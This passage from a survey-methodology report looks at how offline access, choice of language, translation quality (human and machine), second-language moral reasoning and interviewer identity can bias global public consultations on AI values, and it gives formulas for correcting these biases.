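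Several things besides internet access could have contributed to the gap. About half the phone participants were 75 or over. In the online sample, each additional decade of age reduced the odds of expecting a personal benefit by 16%, after allowing for education and other traits. If the phone participants were 25 years older on average, their age would lower the share expecting a benefit from 40% to about 30%, which explains less than half of the gap. They may also have answered differently because an interviewer read the questions aloud, and DSIT advises caution with the comparison for that reason.

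Not all the phone participants were offline. They qualified by agreeing with three of five statements, including "I don't tend to use email" and one about preferring to shop in person, so someone who sometimes goes online could easily qualify. The contractor also called people from a named list instead of dialling at random, so the participants may not have been typical of digitally disengaged people.

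Even if the whole gap came from access, it would have little effect on a national average in a rich country. With 7% of people offline, a 23-point difference shifts the average by 1.6 points. With 68% offline, the same difference would shift it by almost 16 points. However, the views of British pensioners are a poor guide to those of offline people in Malawi.

In Kenya, a difference between two surveys could easily be mistaken for coverage bias. When Gallup surveyed Kenyans for the 2021 World Risk Poll, 57% expected AI to mostly harm people and no more than 25% expected it to mostly help. Two years later, Kenya was among the most positive of the 21 countries in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New SRI/PEARL survey now published, reveals worldwide public opinion about AI*, which collected nearly 24,000 responses in 12 languages. The participants were probably all online, since an average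 of 40% had used ChatGPT within a year of its release. But ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the questions were different. Gallup asked Kenyans to imagine autonomous robots over the next 20 years, while the Institute's researchers asked about general feelings towards AI. Either change could have affected the results more than the absence of offline people did.

### Values, knowledge and missing opinions

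Offline people can answer differently because they want something different from AI, know less about it, or more often have no opinion. Organisers need to tell these reasons apart because each calls for a different response.

A difference in values should remain when people have the same information. Religion is a plausible example. In the World Risk Poll, among people who had both internet access and post-secondary education, 47% of those for whom religion was important expected AI to help, compared with 64% of the others. Differences in access or schooling are unlikely to explain this gap. If offline people are more religious, an online consultation that ignores religion will underrepresent both offline people and their values.

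People with more education and higher incomes tend to know more about AI. Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026) covers 42,151 adults in 36 countries and draws on separate surveys in the United States. In all 37 countries, people with more education were more likely to have heard a lot about AI. In the Philippines, 53% of people with higher incomes had heard a lot, compared with 26% of those with lower incomes. In Bangladesh, 4% of adults had heard a lot about AI.

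People who know more about AI tend to be more optimistic about it. Poushter and colleagues found that 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. In the British online sample, people who couldn't explain AI had half the odds of expecting a personal benefit, even after the analysts adjusted for age, education, sex, ethnicity and region. Some of the pessimism among offline people may therefore fade as they learn about AI or use it. Organisers could test this by giving a randomly chosen half of the participants a short, neutral explanation before asking for their views. If the gap between online and offline people is smaller in that half than in the other, differences in knowledge are part of the cause.

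People can have sensible opinions about AI without having used it. Lau and Nugroho report that many non-users who had heard of AI gave reasoned answers in Gallup's 48 test interviews across four countries. Someone who has never used a chatbot can still have a view on whether a bank should let software reject a loan application. Ignoring answers from people who know little about AI would exclude many of the people the organisers had worked to include.

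A gap in positive answers can also arise because one group gives fewer opinions. In the World Risk Poll, 70% of people with internet access chose either "mostly help" or "mostly harm", compared with 60% of those without. Among those who chose, 63% of people with access and 47% of people without said "mostly help". That is 44% of everyone with access and 28% of everyone without, a gap of 16 points. If 70% of people without access had chosen, and split in the same proportions, their "mostly help" share would have been 33%. Missing opinions therefore account for about 5 of the 16 points, and the other 11 come from differences among people who chose.

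Organisers should publish "don't know" as a separate answer. Dropping these answers treats undecided people as if they would split like everyone else in their group, which nobody has checked. In several countries Pew surveyed, people who went online less or had less education were less likely to answer, so dropping the "don't know" answers reduces the influence of the groups that were already hardest to reach.

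### Questions on which access may matter little

Leaving these people out arguably matters less when a consultation asks about values than when it asks for forecasts. People can have views about honesty, fairness or who should be responsible for a mistake without an internet connection. Most of the evidence above comes from asking people to predict whether AI will do good or harm, whereas consultations often ask what rules it should follow.

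Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary regulations whose features varied at random. Regulations that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those that put innovation first. People with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety less strongly than everyone else, but the broad pattern was the same. This suggests that an online consultation could correctly show that the public prefers safety to innovation but underestimate how strongly.

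Support for regulation, by contrast, was stronger among people with more education, income and knowledge of AI. If that trend continues among offline people, an online survey will overstate support for regulation. The survey company recruited everyone through the internet, so the study left out offline people, including those in India and South Africa, and can show only how education matters among people who are online.

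The British figures offer some support for the optimistic view. Trust in the NHS differed by only 5 points between the two samples, and both groups' top two worries about data were that companies would sell it for profit and that organisations would fail to keep it secure. But trust in academic researchers differed by 34 points. An organiser could not have told in advance from the two trust questions themselves which one was safe to ask online.

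A consultation can tolerate more bias if it reports only which option is ahead than if it reports percentages. If safety leads innovation by 12 points among online people and 24% of the population is offline, offline people would have to favour innovation by 38 points to tie the overall result. If 68% were offline, a lead of about 6 points would be enough. The case for relying on online answers is therefore reasonable for lopsided questions in well-connected countries, but weak for close questions in poor ones.

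### Measuring the difference with a small follow-up

Organisers can estimate the difference for their own questions before paying for a full offline study. They can ask a small random sample of offline people the few questions that matter most and compare the answers with those from the web survey.

Suppose 58% of 1,000 web participants agree with a statement and 40% of 200 offline participants do. The difference is 18 points, with a margin of error of about 7.5. Multiplying both by the offline share gives the coverage bias and its margin of error. For the world, the bias is 4.3 points, plus or minus 1.8, and the corrected result is 53.7%. Where 68% are offline, the bias is 12.2 points, plus or minus 5.1, and the corrected result is 45.8%. In the first case, the organisers could publish the corrected figure without running the larger study. In the second, the majority becomes a probable minority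 after correction, which is a good argument for funding that study.

The number of offline interviews needed depends on how many people are offline. For an answer near 50%, a random sample of n people has a margin of error of 0.98 / √n. Multiplying this by m gives the uncertainty that the offline sample adds to the estimated bias. To keep that below a chosen limit e:

Offline interviews needed = (0.98 × m / e)²

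| Where | Share offline | Bias if the difference is 20 points | Offline interviews for e = 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 7% | 1.4 points | 12 |
| World | 24% | 4.8 points | About 140 |
| Low-income countries | 68% | 13.6 points | About 1,110 |

Organisers would learn almost nothing about offline people themselves from twelve interviews. Twelve are enough for the national figure only because the group is so small. If the sample is clustered in a few villages or needs heavy weighting, organisers should multiply these numbers by the design effect.

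The follow-up should also include some internet users, interviewed in the same way and with the same wording. Otherwise the organisers won't know, as in the British case, whether people answered differently because they were offline or because they were speaking to an interviewer. Comparing two groups reduces precision, and with 200 people in each, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points.

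How the follow-up sample is selected matters more than its size. Interviewers should ask directly about recent internet use instead of inferring it from age or discomfort with technology, and record how many people had never heard of AI. In low-income countries, where many people have no phone, they have to do at least part of the follow-up face to face. If they do it all by phone, and people without phones hold different views from those they reach, the corrected result will still be wrong.

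## Choosing the languages and translating the questions

Organisers need questions in the languages of the people they hope to reach, whether for the main consultation or for a small follow-up with offline people. No budget covers all of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, so they have to decide which to add and when to stop.

### Which languages to offer

Large surveys usually require a translation into any language spoken by at least a set share of a country's population. The European Social Survey sets that share at 5%, counting first-language speakers. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) reports that the World Values Survey sets it at 15% and that its latest wave had more than 50 translations. These rules suit surveys that compare countries, but they would treat language groups unequally in a global consultation, because 5%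 of India is more than 70 million people and 5% of Estonia is fewer than 70,000.

The number of first-language speakers also overstates how many people a translation adds, since many of them could have answered in another language. A more useful figure is the share of the target population who can answer well in the new language but in none of those already offered. Organisers can start with the language that covers the most people, then add the one that brings in the most new people, recalculating after each addition.

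Afrobarometer's interviews in Nigeria give a rough idea of these shares, because its interviewers record the language they used. The World Bank's *Q103. Language of interview* (2025) covers the 1,600 interviews of Round 9. Two entries of the same name in the International Household Survey Network's catalogue cover Rounds 5 and 7.

| Language | Round 5 | Round 7 | Round 9 | Running total, Round 9 |
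|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 38.5% | 49.9% | 44.9% | 44.9% |
| Hausa | 34.0% | 32.7% | 34.9% | 79.9% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 5.7% | 3.3% | 12.7% | 92.6% |
| Yoruba | 13.6% | 10.9% | 4.9% | 97.5% |
| Igbo | 8.3% | 2.7% | 2.5% | 100% |

English and Hausa cover four-fifths of the interviews. Each further language adds much less, especially after the fifth. In Round 2, when interviewers used many more languages, the same five made up 93% of interviews and the next largest, Tiv, added 1.7%, according to IHSN's *Q97 Language of Interview*.

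Yoruba's share fell by almost two-thirds between Rounds 5 and 9, while Pidgin's more than doubled. About a decade is too short for the number of Yoruba speakers to fall that much, so people who know several languages probably answered in a different one. Hausa's share stayed between 33% and 35% throughout, and the combined share of English, Pidgin, Yoruba and Igbo stayed between 65% and 67%. This suggests that those four languages partly substitute for one another and that Hausa does not, so an organiser who can afford only one translation besides English should choose Hausa.

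These are unweighted counts, and they hide anyone who spoke none of the languages on offer.

The coverage-bias formula helps organisers decide when to stop adding languages. If people interviewed in Hausa differ from everyone else by 20 points, leaving them out shifts the national result by 7 points. If people interviewed in Igbo differ by the same amount, leaving them out shifts it by half a point. Preparing a translation costs about the same for either language, but Afrobarometer conducted 559 interviews in Hausa and only 40 in Igbo, so the translation cost per interview was about 14 times as high for Igbo. If only the national average matters, three or four languages are probably enough. But the Igbo are one of Nigeria's largest ethnic groups, and an organiser who claims to be consulting Nigerians may find it hard to justify to them leaving out their language to save money.

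### Speaking, reading and arguing in a language

Afrobarometer's interviewers ask their questions aloud, so its figures do not show who could read a questionnaire. Nigerian Pidgin is mainly a spoken language, and someone who speaks it all day may find written Pidgin harder to follow than written English. For colloquial languages, the research company ORB International has its interviewers meet and agree on an oral translation, so they do not each improvise their own.

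Discussing ethics in a language takes more fluency than everyday use. A trader who bargains in English every day may still struggle to explain in English why a chatbot should or should not keep a secret. Afrobarometer's *Linguistic diversity in Africa* lists translating complex concepts into dozens of languages among the survey's challenges, along with finding interviewers who speak the respondent's language. Organisers could ask people separately which languages they speak, which they can read a letter in, and which they would choose for an argument about right and wrong. They should use the second answer to choose languages for a web survey and the third to choose languages for a group deliberation.

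### When only English is offered

The founder of Besample, a platform that recruits research participants in 42 countries, describes the effects of English-only studies in Behavioral Scientist's *Helping Scientists Take Their Research Global*. In Turkey, some people refused to take part because they found the lack of a Turkish version disrespectful. In Kazakhstan, people dropped out at the consent form because they take formal agreements seriously and thought it risky to sign a page of dense legal English they could not fully understand. A consultation that translates its questions but leaves the consent form in English could lose people for the same reason.

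Many online surveys include attention checks, questions meant to catch participants who are not reading carefully. Besample found that participants with weaker English could fail these checks and still give good answers to everything else. Discarding the responses of everyone who fails would therefore exclude some people because of their English.

Outside English-speaking countries, people who read and write English well have often been to good schools. An English-only consultation, like an online one, may therefore overrepresent people who know more about AI and tend to be more optimistic about it. Even fluent speakers can feel more detached from material in a foreign language, which matters for moral questions.

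The Turkish and Kazakh cases in Behavioral Scientist are anecdotes. It gives no refusal or dropout rates, and its author sells access to the participants whom English-only studies miss. Besample recommends translating wherever average English proficiency is below 50%, and suggests that English may work in former British colonies such as India, South Africa and Kenya. Nigeria is also a former British colony, but Afrobarometer held 55% of its interviews there in languages other than English. Some of those people could have managed in English, but the steady share of interviews in Hausa suggests that many could not.

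### How team translation works

Most large academic surveys in Europe now use a method called TRAPD, short for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016), in *Translation*, a chapter of the University of Michigan's guidelines for cross-cultural surveys, set out the steps:

1. Two translators work separately from the original questionnaire and note down anything they are unsure about. Ideally both translate all of it. An experienced team can save money by dealing out the pages in turn, like cards, so that each translator sees every topic.
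2. The translators and a reviewer meet and go through the drafts question by question. They pick one version, combine the two or write a new one. Hearing the questions aloud helps them notice wording that nobody would use in speech.
3. An adjudicator settles what the meeting could not and decides whether the translation is ready to test.
4. Interviewers try it on a small number of people like those in the target population, and the team changes whatever they misunderstand.
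5. Throughout, the team records its decisions, including places where the translation could not fully match the original.

The translators bring different skills. *Evaluating the Feasibility of Using ChatGPT for Cross-cultural Survey Translation* (Sorato and Zavala-Rojas, 2025) describes an experiment in which one translator was a professional with at least five years' practice and the other was a social scientist who knew how questionnaires work. An organiser who can afford only one translator can still invite other bilingual people to the review meeting.

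Small differences in translation can change survey results. One European team translated "herbal remedies" with the technical term *phytotherapie*, and an independent assessor approved it, although most people probably did not know the word. In a comparison of health surveys in China, Germany, Sweden and the United States, inconsistent translations of "fair" health produced different patterns of answers. After the World Values Survey changed some of its translations in later waves, researchers could no longer follow trends in some countries. An organiser of a recurring survey such as Global Dialogues should keep old wording unless it is clearly wrong, and mark a break in the data wherever the wording changes.

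Some faults in translated questions come from the English original. *Advance translation in the 5th round of the European Social Survey (ESS)* (Dorer, 2011) describes how teams in Switzerland and Poland translated a draft into French and Polish while the English version could still be changed. If a translator has to ask which of two meanings the question's writer intended, English speakers may also be reading the question in two ways.

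Mohler and colleagues say translation is a very small part of a survey budget, though they give no figure. They also argue that the team method costs no more than the alternatives, because organisers would have to pay someone to review a single translator's work anyway, unless they accepted it unchecked.

### What back-translation misses

Back-translation is the older check. One person translates the questionnaire, a second translates it back into English without seeing the original, and the organisers compare the two English texts. Organisers like it because they can compare the texts without knowing the other language.

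In *Assessing the use of back translation* (2017), Behr re-examined records from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. People who repeated the comparison of the original questions with their back-translations flagged different problems from the official checkers. Behr then had native speakers examine the translations themselves. Their review showed that back-translation had found some real faults but had also raised many false alarms and missed many problems.

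Back-translation misses some faults because a poor literal translation can turn back into perfect English. In Sorato and Zavala-Rojas's experiment, German translators rendered "extremely important" as *äußerst wichtig*. The language model they tested used *extrem*, which Germans often use for something radical or excessive. *Extrem* translates back into English as "extremely", the same word as in the original.

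Besample's experience in Indonesia shows the same weakness in back-translation. Its form offered *pria* for "male", which any back-translator would accept, yet a surprising number of Indonesians chose "other". When Besample added a text box, young men typed in *laki-laki*, because to them *pria meant* an older man. Only people in the target population could have revealed this, and a pretest would probably have caught it.

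Back-translation is still useful as an extra check in a language that nobody on the central team reads, because it can catch a missing sentence or a lost "not". But it is a poor substitute for having native speakers read the translated questions.

### Asking about autonomy and neutrality

Suppose a consultation asks, "Should an AI assistant respect the user's autonomy, or should it be neutral?" This question is unclear in every language, including English, even though people who work on AI ethics would recognise the terms. "Neutral" could mean taking no side, presenting all sides, refusing to answer or speaking without emotion, and none of these is the opposite of respecting autonomy.

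The German word *Selbstbestimmung*, or self-determination, comes closer to the idea of running one's own life than *Autonomie*, which in ordinary use often refers to political self-rule. The resemblance between *Autonomie* and the English "autonomy" can mislead translators. The University of Michigan's *Examples of Common Causes of Mistranslation* gives "intimate" and German *intim* as another pair that look alike but do not always match in meaning.

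In French, *autonomie* is an everyday word that can refer to how long a phone battery lasts or to an old person's ability to live without help. A French participant might reasonably think the question is about whether people should manage without an assistant.

A Swahili translator might use *uhuru*, which means both freedom and independence from colonial rule. That makes the question broader and more political than the English one. "Neutral" becomes a phrase meaning roughly "not leaning to any side", which removes the ambiguity by keeping only one of the word's senses. One common term for "artificial intelligence" is *akili bandia*, but *bandia* also describes counterfeit money and fake medicine. Another, *akili mnemba*, avoids this association but may be unfamiliar to many people. Usage differs between Kenya and Tanzania, so speakers from both countries should agree on the wording before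 the pretest.

A perfect term would not help someone who has never heard of AI, which in Gallup's surveys was most people in Malawi and Bangladesh. The organisers can avoid both problems by describing a situation:

*A woman has a steady job but wants to leave it and open a shop. She asks a computer program on her phone to help her plan. The program has information that most shops like hers close within two years. Should it help her without mentioning this, tell her and then help if she still wants to go ahead, or try to persuade her to keep her job?*

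The question about neutrality needs its own situation, in which two neighbours disagree about a new tax and each asks the program who is right. The program could give its own view, explain both views without choosing, or decline to answer. The second and third options are both "neutral" in English, so this version also separates people who would have given the same answer to the original question.

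The concrete version measures opinions about shops and taxes as well as autonomy and neutrality, and people might answer differently if the woman were a man or the choice were about medicine. Asking about several situations per value reduces this problem but lengthens the questionnaire. To keep the results comparable, organisers should use the same situations in English instead of giving English speakers the abstract question. Where a situation makes no sense locally, they can use the closest one that does and report the change.

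There is some evidence that short scenarios remain clear after translation. For *RealityTest* (2026), a survey about how people find out whether they are talking to an AI, researchers translated scenarios by machine and asked participants how clear they were. Only 2.2% of responses gave a low score, with no significant difference between languages. However, people can find a question clear and still understand it differently from how its author intended.

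Translation looks riskier for less well-resourced languages. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), researchers translated scenarios about rights from English into Zulu and other languages, then back again. The Zulu back-translations shared noticeably fewer words with the originals than the others did, though their meaning stayed fairly close.

### Machine translation and the checking it needs

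Language models can draft a questionnaire in dozens of languages in minutes, so organisers could offer many more languages, but whether they should use the drafts depends heavily on the language.

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest figures by language. It compared Microsoft's translation software with professional translators on 148 passages from a hospital's instructions for patients going home. Other professionals graded the translations without knowing which ones the software had produced, and counted errors serious enough to affect care.

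| Language | Passages with a serious error, software | Passages with a serious error, professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

These results come from medical instructions and a dedicated translation system, so they may not apply fully to survey questions or language models. Still, an organiser who tested the software only in Spanish would not have discovered its problems in Somali. The professionals also made serious errors, which is a good reason to review their work too.

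Tests of AI translation on questionnaires have mostly covered European languages. In *Using AI in Forward-Backward Translation of Questionnaires*, Andersen (2026) had ChatGPT (with the old GPT-3.5 model) and Microsoft's Copilot translate 26 questionnaire items on prostate cancer screening into Polish. Two native speakers found and corrected major errors in two of ChatGPT's items (7.7%) and three of Copilot's (11.5%). Most of these errors came from adding or dropping a word such as "not".

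An error like that is easy to miss and can seriously distort the results. If 60% of people agree with a statement, about 40% will agree with its opposite, so a lost "not" would create a false 20-point difference between two language groups. At ChatGPT's error rate, a 20-item questionnaire would contain about 1.5 major errors on average. If errors occur independently across items, the chance of at least one major error is about 80%.

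Sorato and Zavala-Rojas tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, on 26 items that experts had chosen as hard to translate from English to German. It had trouble with the word "extremely", job titles, masculine and feminine forms, and instructions to interviewers. It usually translated "neither agree nor disagree" differently from the human team, though earlier surveys had used the model's versions too. Five specialists compared the two translations without being told which was which. They generally preferred the human one, but were unanimous on only five items, and judged the model's version better on another five. Showing the model examples of earlier survey translations improved its work more than any other change to its instructions.

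Other studies give scores, which are not error rates. *Can machine translation match human expertise?* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely GPT-4's translations of health questionnaires matched the wording of human ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores ranged from 0.31 in Arabic to 0.91 in Dutch. A low score may only mean that GPT-4 used different words that work just as well. Every machine and human translation scored much higher once a machine had translated it back into English, which is another reason not to be reassured by a good back-translation.

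The GPT models in these tests are several generations old, so current ones probably make fewer errors, at least in widely used languages. In *HealMed* (2026), experts rated machine translations of medical material in eight languages above 4.7 out of 5 on average. Swahili scored lowest, but different experts rated each language, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Experts edited the German and Thai texts more heavily than the Swahili ones despite rating them higher, so an organiser can't judge quality from the amount of editing alone.

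Cultural fit is another difficulty. In *Be My Cheese?* (2025), Korean translations scored 86% across all criteria, Swedish 78%, Gujarati 71% and Malayalam 69%, and translations into every language tested needed human correction. *More Parameters Than Populations* (2025), a review of language models in survey research, found few studies that systematically tested several languages or populations. There is even less evidence on AI value questions in languages such as Hausa.

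A sensible compromise is to have a language model write one of the two first drafts and a human translator the other, and keep the rest of the team method. Using models for both drafts would be cheaper, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, which the review meeting would then miss when comparing the drafts. The translator should finish before seeing the model's draft, because a fluent text discourages people from looking for a better one. Native speakers should then check every negation, the strength and order of the answer options, gendered forms and politeness, and test the result on people who have not seen the English. Most of the cost of adding a language comes from this work, so a free first draft makes a small language only somewhat cheaper to include.

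## Checking whether language changed the answers

When two language groups answer a carefully translated question differently, they may hold different views, or the language may have changed their answers. Suppose 62% of English-language participants in an American consultation agree that a chatbot should follow a user's wishes even if it predicts the user will regret it, compared with 50% of Spanish-language participants. Language could have contributed to this 12-point gap in four ways.

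| Cause | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The translated question asks something else | *Autonomie* makes a French participant think of managing without help |
| Scale use | People with the same opinion pick different points on the scale | "Strongly agree" sounds more extreme in one language, so fewer people choose it |
| Norms and memories | The language brings different rules, facts or experiences to mind | Someone who learned about politics in English recalls more of it in English |
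| Second-language reasoning | People understand the question but judge it differently because it is not in their first language | They become more willing to sacrifice one person to save five |

Problems with meaning and scale use are faults in the questionnaire, and organisers should try to remove them. Researchers disagree about whether the other two causes, shifts in norms and reasoning, are also faults, because they may be part of what a person really thinks.

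### Assigning bilinguals to a language at random

The most direct check is to recruit people who are fluent in both languages and randomly assign each person to answer in one of them. The two halves should then be alike in age, schooling and politics, so a gap too large to be sampling error must come from the language. Organisers need finished questionnaires in both languages, a fluency test and many participants. With n people in each half and answers near 50%, the margin of error on the gap is about 1.39 / √n, or 4.4 points for 1,000 people per half. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point effect, organisers need roughly 1,570 people in each half.

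Comparing the answers of people who chose their own language is cheaper but gives much weaker evidence. The political scientists Taeku Lee and Efrén Pérez found that Latinos interviewed in English had stronger views on US politics and knew more about it than those interviewed in Spanish. They adjusted for other traits, but only those the surveys had measured. Latinos who choose English may have spent more of their lives in American schools and workplaces, which could also explain the difference.

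Pérez, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Unexpected, but consistent and pre-registered*, instead randomly assigned people to answer in English or Spanish. They recruited 1,645 Latino adults who described themselves as very or completely fluent in both languages, and asked how strongly they supported four COVID-19 measures, such as a national mask mandate. Answering in Spanish lowered support by 5 to 6 points on a 100-point scale, with a margin of error of about 4. The researchers had predicted that Spanish would raise support by bringing community-minded norms to mind. Support fell whether participants had read a health message about their community or one about themselves.

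The researchers think information explains the difference. English-language television networks in the United States had carried far more COVID-19 stories than Spanish-language ones, and more misinformation circulated in Spanish. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary what people knew. The result would look the same if Spanish speakers were more reluctant to choose the top of a seven-point scale.

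Pérez and Margit Tavits ran similar experiments in Estonia, where many people speak both Estonian and Russian. Estonian has no grammatical future tense. In *Language Shapes People's Time Perspective and Support for Future-Oriented Policies*, they predicted that this would make the future feel closer, and bilinguals who answered in Estonian were more supportive of policies with long-term aims. Language made no difference for a policy with no obvious connection to time. In *Language Influences Public Attitudes toward Gender Equality*, Pérez and Tavits (2019) compared answers from 1,200 bilinguals to study the effect of grammatical gender, which Russian has and Estonian lacks. Random assignment can show that language affected the answers, but not that grammar was the reason, because Estonian and Russian also differ in their media, history and speakers.

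The language people answer in can also change which issues seem important to them. In two experiments reported in *Language Heightens the Political Salience of Ethnic Divisions* (2018), bilinguals who answered in a minority language ranked ethnic relations as a more important political issue and were more likely to identify the anti-minority party correctly. An AI consultation that asked people to rank their worries could get a similar result, since discrimination might come to mind more easily in a minority language.

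Kenya is closer to the situation of most global consultations, because organisers there are often tempted to use only English. In *How Language Shapes Public Opinion*, Rhee and Yang assigned 1,549 people to take an online survey in English or Swahili. People who answered in English scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on questions about political facts, or about 15 percentage points on a question that half of people get right. They were also more likely to say they had voted or attended meetings, and less likely to say they had protested. The effects on knowledge and participation appeared only among people with good English. An English-only consultation in Kenya could therefore make the same people look better informed and more involved in official politics than a Swahili one would.

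English questionnaires can also hide differences between countries. *The foreign language effects on strategic behavior games* describes an experiment by Harzing, who had non-native speakers of English from 24 countries answer a questionnaire in English or in their own language. Answers from different regions were more alike when the questionnaire was in English. If this also holds for questions about AI, English-only consultations will exaggerate how much people in different countries agree.

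### Moral judgement in a second language

Many AI consultations ask moral questions, and people sometimes answer these differently in a language they learned later in life. Psychologists call this the foreign-language effect. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) asked 317 people in the US, South Korea, France and Israel to imagine standing on a footbridge while a train heads towards five people on the track below. They could save the five only by pushing a heavy man into the train's path, which would kill him. Of those who read the dilemma in their native language, 20% said they would push him, compared with 33% of those who read it in a foreign language.

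The second experiment tested 725 students who spoke Spanish and English, and the gap was larger, at 18% in the native language and 44% in the foreign one. The students also answered a milder version in which they could save the five by switching the train to a track where it would kill one person. In that version, 81% chose to switch in their native language and 80% in the foreign one.

The milder dilemma helps to rule out guessing. If some foreign-language readers had not understood the text and picked answers at random, more of them would have chosen to push the man, because guessing moves any result towards 50%. But about 81% of all foreign-language readers would have had to guess to raise that figure from 18% to 44%. The same amount of guessing would have reduced the share who chose to switch from 81% to about 56%, but that share hardly changed. Organisers can copy this check by including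 one question that most people answer yes to and another that most answer no to.

Both experiments had weaknesses. In the first, only the foreign-language packet contained a comprehension check, and the researchers excluded people who failed it, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. In the second, everyone in a classroom answered in the same language. Students in the same class may share views, so 725 students assigned by class provide less information than 725 assigned individually.

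Later research suggests the effect is smaller and less consistent. In *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations across 46 samples with 9,672 people. The effect was 0.32 for dilemmas that involve harming someone directly. An effect of that size would raise the share willing to push the man from 18% to about 28%, well below the 44% in the classroom experiment. They found no reliable effect for less direct harm or for everyday moral stories. *Beyond Trolleyology* cites a meta-analysis in which even the effect for direct harm was below the usual threshold for a small effect.

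Some replications found no effect of language. In *Meanness trumps language*, Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues (2023) gave 16 dilemmas to 52 students who had spoken Catalan and Spanish from an early age. Half the dilemmas were in each language, and the language made no difference to the answers. A thesis, *Wait, Did I Do That?*, reports the same for 119 German and 68 Dutch speakers with very good English. Both studies were small enough that they could have missed a modest effect.

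High fluency may explain these null results. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 57 experiments and found that people with intermediate skills showed the effect in nearly 85% of experiments on direct harm, while results for very fluent people followed no clear pattern. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) also found a weaker effect among more proficient speakers. But *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi and Russo, 2021) found that proficiency made no difference, although the similarity of the two languages did. The disagreement is hard to settle because most of these experiments had people rate their own fluency.

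In AI consultations, the risk that language changes people's answers is probably greatest for questions about harming someone or breaking a strong rule, such as whether a chatbot may deceive one person to protect several others. Language is unlikely to affect their answers about how long a chatbot's replies should be.

### Separating a language from its foreignness

Bialek, Milczarski and colleagues (2025), in *Utilitarian moral agents are perceived as braver and more moral when judged*, tested the effect in Tanzania, where people often learn Swahili informally rather than as a foreign language at school. They interviewed 103 native Chagga speakers about a man who sacrifices one villager to save five from stampeding wildebeest. People who heard the story in Swahili rated him 1.15 points more moral on a 10-point scale than those who heard it in Chagga (uncertainty range 0.5 to 1.8).

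One interpreter produced the translations, and nobody independently verified them. A slightly softer word for "sacrifice" in the Swahili version could have caused some or all of the difference. All the participants were native speakers of Chagga, so everyone who heard the Swahili version heard it in a second language, and the study could not separate the effect of the wording from the effect of hearing a second language.

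Costa and colleagues could separate them because they tested native speakers of both languages. Let L be the effect of using English instead of Spanish, whatever a person's first language, and F the effect of answering in a foreign language. If both effects are the same size in the two groups and simply add up:

Effect of English on native Spanish speakers = L + F

Effect of English on native English speakers = L − F

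Half the sum of the two effects gives L, and half the difference gives F. English raised the share of native Spanish speakers willing to push the man from 19% to 47%, an effect of 28 points. Among native English speakers, 18% would push him in English and 40% in Spanish, so the effect of English was −22 points. L is therefore 3 points and F is 25, each with a margin of error of about 6.5 points. Almost all of the shift came from using a foreign language, and the data are compatible with English and Spanish themselves having no effect.

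This calculation needs a reasonable number of native speakers of each language who also speak the other. Organisers will struggle to find them for English and Hausa, because few native speakers of English learn Hausa. L still combines the effects of translation, scale use and the norms that go with each language.

Foreignness and norms may not be separate causes. Costa and colleagues thought that a foreign language reduces emotion. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found that it did so in both the footbridge dilemma and the milder one, but that this did not explain the change in judgement. They suggest that people find it harder to recall social and moral norms in a foreign language.

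### When the interviewer affects the answer

In a spoken interview, participants also respond to the person asking. In *Who's asking?*, Adida, Ferree and colleagues (2016) found in Afrobarometer data from 14 African countries that people gave systematically different answers depending on whether the interviewer belonged to their own ethnic group. The differences were largest where the two groups had a history of political competition and conflict, or where one of the two people shared an ethnic group with the head of state. The size of the differences also depended on the question. The interviewer's ethnicity may affect answers about police using AI to identify people, but probably not opinions on how a chatbot should word an apology.

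The effect of the interviewer's identity is easy to mistake for an effect of language. In Nigeria, someone who conducts interviews in Hausa will often be Hausa, so changing the language usually means changing the interviewer too. To separate the two effects, organisers need bilingual interviewers from at least two ethnic groups, and must randomise both the interviewer and the language. With two groups and two languages, this gives four combinations to compare. If organisers cannot afford that, they should at least record each interviewer's first language and ethnic group, where it is safe and legal to do so, and check whether answers given in the same language differ by the interviewer's background.

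A written web survey has no interviewer, but respondents can still feel some social pressure. Rhee and Yang suggest that Kenyans may think the government is behind a survey in English, because English is the language of official business. An AI company's name on the first page could create similar pressure in any language.

### Testing whether the questions measure the same thing

If bilinguals are scarce, analysts can look for problems in the answers themselves. Tests of measurement equivalence check whether several questions about one attitude, such as trust in AI, work in the same way in each language. The usual model for each question is:

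Answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The loading is how much the answer changes when the underlying attitude changes by one unit. The intercept is where the answer starts, so it captures a tendency to agree with that question regardless of the attitude. Analysts fit the model to both languages and add the following conditions one at a time:

1. **Same structure.** The same questions belong together in both languages. If a question about privacy goes with trust in one language and with fear of the government in the other, analysts should not compare the groups on a single trust score.
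2. **Same loadings.** A change in trust moves each answer by the same amount in both languages. Analysts can then compare relationships, for instance whether trust rises with education more steeply in one group.
3. **Same intercepts.** People with the same level of trust give the same answers on average in both languages. Only then is it fair to compare the groups' averages.

Suppose English and Spanish speakers trust AI equally, and their true average is 50 out of 100. One of four questions has a harsher Spanish wording that lowers answers by 5 points. Spanish speakers average 45 on that question and 50 on the other three, so their overall score is 1.25 points too low. The test can detect this because the intercept for that question doesn't fit the pattern of the other three.

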